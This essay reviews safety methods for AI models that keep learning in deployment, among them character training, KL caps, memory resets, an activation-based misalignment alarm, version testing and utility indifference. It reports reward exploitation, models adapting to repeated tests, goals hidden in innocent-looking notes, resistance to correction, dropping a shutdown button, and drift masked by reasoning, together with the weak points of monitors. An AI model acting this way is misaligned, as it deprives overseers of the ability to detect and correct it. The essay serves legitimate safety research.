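Character training teaches a model general traits, such as honesty, that should carry over to situations the training didn't cover. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a model that learns in deployment could get a little of this training every day before going back into service. The post compares this to a 2026 protocol, apparently Composer's. But Jackson and colleagues describe no character training, so nobody seems to have tried doing it daily.

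Character training has a clear advantage over a renewed reference model because it can pull the system back towards a fixed target. Suppose that each day's learning moves a trait 0.02 away from its target on some scale, and character training then removes half of the total deviation. The deviation left after each repair will settle at 0.02. If each repair removes only a tenth, it will settle at 0.18. With no repair, or for a trait that the training didn't cover, the deviation would reach 2 after 100 days.

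How much repair a model needs depends on how well its character survives other training, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial behaviour in realistic settings can make a model's alignment more robust. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) cites work in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later reinforcement learning for capabilities. It also cites work in which some effects of alignment training were lost during later capabilities training, and a small share of conflicting examples could erase them. In other work it cites, giving models documents that described reward hacking as acceptable didn't prevent emergent misalignment once they had learned to hack. This matters for Composer, which found ways to exploit its reward at least twice.

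A person or an automated system also has to judge the model's character in every cycle. Each round of training on the judge's scores gives the model another chance to learn what satisfies the judge, which may differ from good character. If the judge is the latest version of the same model, the standard it applies will drift as the model changes.

### Updates that people can read, cap and remove

Restricting updates may be easier than repairing their effects. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends that agents keep as much of their learning as possible in plain language that people can edit and roll back. One method it describes, by Biddulph and Carroll, replaces weight updates with prompt optimization. A second language model sees the agent's answers and their rewards, then proposes a better system prompt. Anyone can read the prompt to see what the agent has learned. But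 the method performs worse than reinforcement learning on the weights, and a single prompt may not have room for every useful strategy.

For agents whose weights do change, the post suggests capping how far they diverge from the last version tested before release, which the developers keep. As the updated agent writes, software adds up the KL divergence between the two versions, and the tested version takes over once the total passes a threshold. Unlike a penalty with a renewed reference, this cap would use the same reference version however many times the agent was updated.

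Even so, a small cap permits rare but serious actions. Suppose the tested version takes a harmful action once in a million runs, and the cap is 1 nat per run. The updated agent could then take that action in up to 9.5% of runs. A much lower cap would prevent this but leave the agent little room to use what it had learned.

Removing memory is the simplest safeguard. Redwood Research's Alex Mallen suggests clearing long-term memory from time to time, dividing it into independent stores, or running some instances without any. Mallen also proposes monitoring an agent with a copy of itself that can't read the agent's memory. The monitor wouldn't see a note that changed the agent's values, but it might miss a bad action because it lacked context.

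All these limits could make an agent less useful. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that an AI could never invent new fields, and then further fields based on those, just by adding to its context. If he is right, agents doing the most ambitious research will need open-ended weight updates, but agents with readable memory could still do a great deal of ordinary work. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* adds that early choices may last, because developers who build their tools around text memories will find it hard to switch.

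Readable text can also carry hidden content. Mallen warns that an agent might easily communicate misaligned goals in notes that look innocent. The experiments on subliminal learning partly support this worry, but only when later models train on the text.

### An alarm inside the network

Developers who can't prevent an unwanted change may still be able to detect it early. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm that monitors a network's activity during training. It uses seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers gave the original model five prompts that called for the trait and five that called for its opposite, combining each prompt with 30 questions. The difference between the model's average activity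 under the two sets of prompts gave the trait's direction.

Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activity had moved along each of seven directions. A statistical model used these seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers. They had fitted it to training runs on four datasets, including insecure code and, as a harmless control, mathematics. The alarm went off when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

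The researchers tested the alarm on 468 checkpoints from four models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, that had trained on three other datasets. The alarm missed four (1.8%) of the 217 checkpoints whose actual rate was above 6%. It gave false alarms on five (2.0%) of the other 251, all in runs that later became dangerous. Replacing the seven traits with random directions raised the share of missed checkpoints to 43.9%.

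The alarm seems to respond to more than the size of a change. Nghiem and colleagues trained some models on reckless stories about extreme sports and others on safety-conscious answers to the same prompts. In the Llama model, the safe answers shifted the activity 72% as far as the reckless stories did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high.

However, it gives little advance warning. Among the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm went off before the model crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. It is therefore mainly useful for deciding when to run more expensive tests.

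The low error rates don't carry over to longer training. In runs of 626 steps, harmless training also moved the activity a long way, and an alarm based only on distance along the main direction of drift went off at about 69% of harmless checkpoints. The researchers built another alarm that used both this distance and the number of steps, and calibrated it with a long harmless run. It missed no dangerous checkpoints, and its false-alarm rate was at most 2.8% for any model. But a version that used all seven trait scores and the number of steps gave false alarms at 95% of the Llama model's harmless checkpoints.

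The original alarm also missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when training changed all the weights instead of an adapter. When the starting model was already misaligned, the alarm missed every dangerous checkpoint, and recalibration didn't make it reliable. This is a serious limitation for continual learning, where each update starts from the result of the last one, because a slowly drifting model could become the new starting point before any alarm went off. Measuring every version against the original model would avoid that, but the trait directions could become outdated as the network's internal representations changed, and would then need realignment like any other probe. Nghiem and colleagues haven't tested the alarm on reinforcement learning, which is how Composer learns.

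### Testing every version

The most direct check is to test what each new version does before releasing it. Cursor does this for coding ability, but tests of values need many more questions. By the earlier estimate, detecting a shift of 0.01 on one topic takes about 1,600 questions. A system that changes every five hours goes through about 1,750 versions a year, so testing every version would take about 2.8 million answers a year for each topic.

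AI researcher Stephanie Chan has argued that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually. Chan (2026) also warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a model may adapt to tests it is given repeatedly, especially if the results affect its training. This can happen even when the scores are not part of the reward. For example, if a test misses a bad version 5% of the time, and developers respond to each failure by training another equally bad version, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the first 20 will pass.

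Easier tests exist for some purposes. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system behaves the same when something irrelevant changes. For example, a self-driving car should respect traffic laws equally by day and by night, even after the laws change. Because testers don't need to know the right answer in each case, the method is attractive for values that are meant to evolve. But it checks only for consistency, so a car that ignored traffic laws both day and night would pass.

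Agents with long memories are harder to test because their behaviour depends on what they have stored. Developers can invent a memory of the right size, but Mallen doubts they can reproduce months of events in which each note influenced the next. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* describes a proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues to put agents through long simulated deployments and train a separate model to forecast how their behaviour will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts could fail if small differences in an agent's experience grow exponentially.

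Developers who test a model only with reasoning on may also miss drift and release the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports on Qwen3.5-9B models fine-tuned on different proportions of harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, the model whose data were 75% harmful was indistinguishable from the one trained on harmless data only. With reasoning off, the same model gave aligned answers to questions about self-interest 30 percentage points less often.

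### Keeping the system open to correction

Detection is useful only if people can then correct the system. An agent that realistically predicts the effects of changing its utility function will resist correction, as the chess program did. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues examined a way to remove the incentive to resist, called utility indifference. The agent has a utility function *U*_N for normal operation and another, *U*_S, which applies once people press a shutdown button. If they press it, the agent also gets a compensating amount:

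*c* = E[*U*_N | not pressed] − E[*U*_S | pressed].

The agent expects the same total either way, so it gains nothing by preventing people from pressing the button or by pressing it itself.

The same calculation works for the chess program, which valued its normal future at 6 and a future as a teacher at 1.5. Compensation of 4.5 makes the two equal, so the program would give up nothing to stop its designers from changing it.

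Soares and colleagues didn't regard this as a full solution. An indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. If maintaining the connection reduces utility from 6 to 5.9, the agent will prefer to go without the button. For the same reason, it has no reason to ensure that any successor it builds has a button. The compensation also makes the agent plan as though nobody will ever press the button, because its expected total always equals E[*U*_N | not pressed].

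A language model has no separate place for *U*_N, *U*_S or *c*. Its willingness to accept correction is a learned disposition in the same weights as everything else, so further training can change it. In the Qwen experiment, acceptance of oversight shifted by 10 to 20 percentage points when at least 75% of the training data were harmful and reasoning was off. Such data are extreme, and ordinary updates may not have the same effect, but the result shows that developers can't rely on corrigibility staying fixed while they repair the model's other values.

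A corrigible system might help preserve its own corrigibility, for instance by reporting signs that it was becoming less willing to accept correction. Mallen similarly suggests that developers ask an AI to search its memory for spreading values, but notes that the AI may stop reporting these values if it comes to share them. A safeguard that doesn't need the system's cooperation is therefore valuable, and Mallen points out that developers can almost always reset an AI to its initial state. However, they have to notice the problem in time, and a reset doesn't reach copies of the agent's files that have already spread.

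### Whether a fixed core could hold the values

Goertzel doubts that putting the values in a part of the system that never changes could work for an AI at or above human level. The parts that can learn would often find ways around the fixed ones. Human values are too ambiguous and changeable for a precise copy of them to be coherent. The system might also persuade, bribe or bargain with people or other AIs to change the fixed part. Having one AI guard another raises the same problem, since the guardian also needs the right motives.

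The objection about human values is strong, and the experiments on representations add to it, because a frozen function that reads a changing network can end up scoring something other than what it originally scored. The other objections count almost as much against Goertzel's own proposal of metagoals. A system that could get around fixed code could presumably also get around a metagoal, and Goertzel concedes that metagoals are unlikely to provide absolute guarantees. A fixed component can also be useful without containing the system's values. For example, developers can use a stored copy of the original weights to restore the version they tested.

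Chan is more hopeful, and suggests that continual learning need not threaten alignment if researchers solve it "in the right ways". Chan draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, in which new experience mostly changes the beliefs at the edge and hardly moves those at the centre, such as the rules of logic. Chan puts fundamental values at the centre too, so a network with this structure could keep its values while it continues to learn new facts. Chan asks whether existing methods against forgetting, including replay and elastic weight consolidation, could be adapted to protect such a core. There is some evidence, which Chan cites, that networks may already learn in layers, with fine-tuning adding a shallow "wrapper" around older circuits.

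That evidence may point the other way, because an assistant's values come largely from post-training and so may be part of the wrapper. Chan mentions in the slides that someone turned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b back into something like a base model by training it on a small collection of text from the internet. The model kept its ability to predict text, which is closer to the centre of the web than the assistant's manners or principles. Elastic weight consolidation also did badly in Li and colleagues' comparison, losing 11.8 points on earlier alignment tasks.

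*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* similarly cautions that learning methods good enough for capabilities may not work as well for alignment. Companies will quickly notice if a model forgets how to program, but a gradual change in its priorities may not affect any score they track. Chan considers how to ensure that the central values are the right ones an open question.

Even a perfectly stable core would not fully solve the problem, because new beliefs outside it, such as beliefs about who counts as a person, can still change what the core values require.
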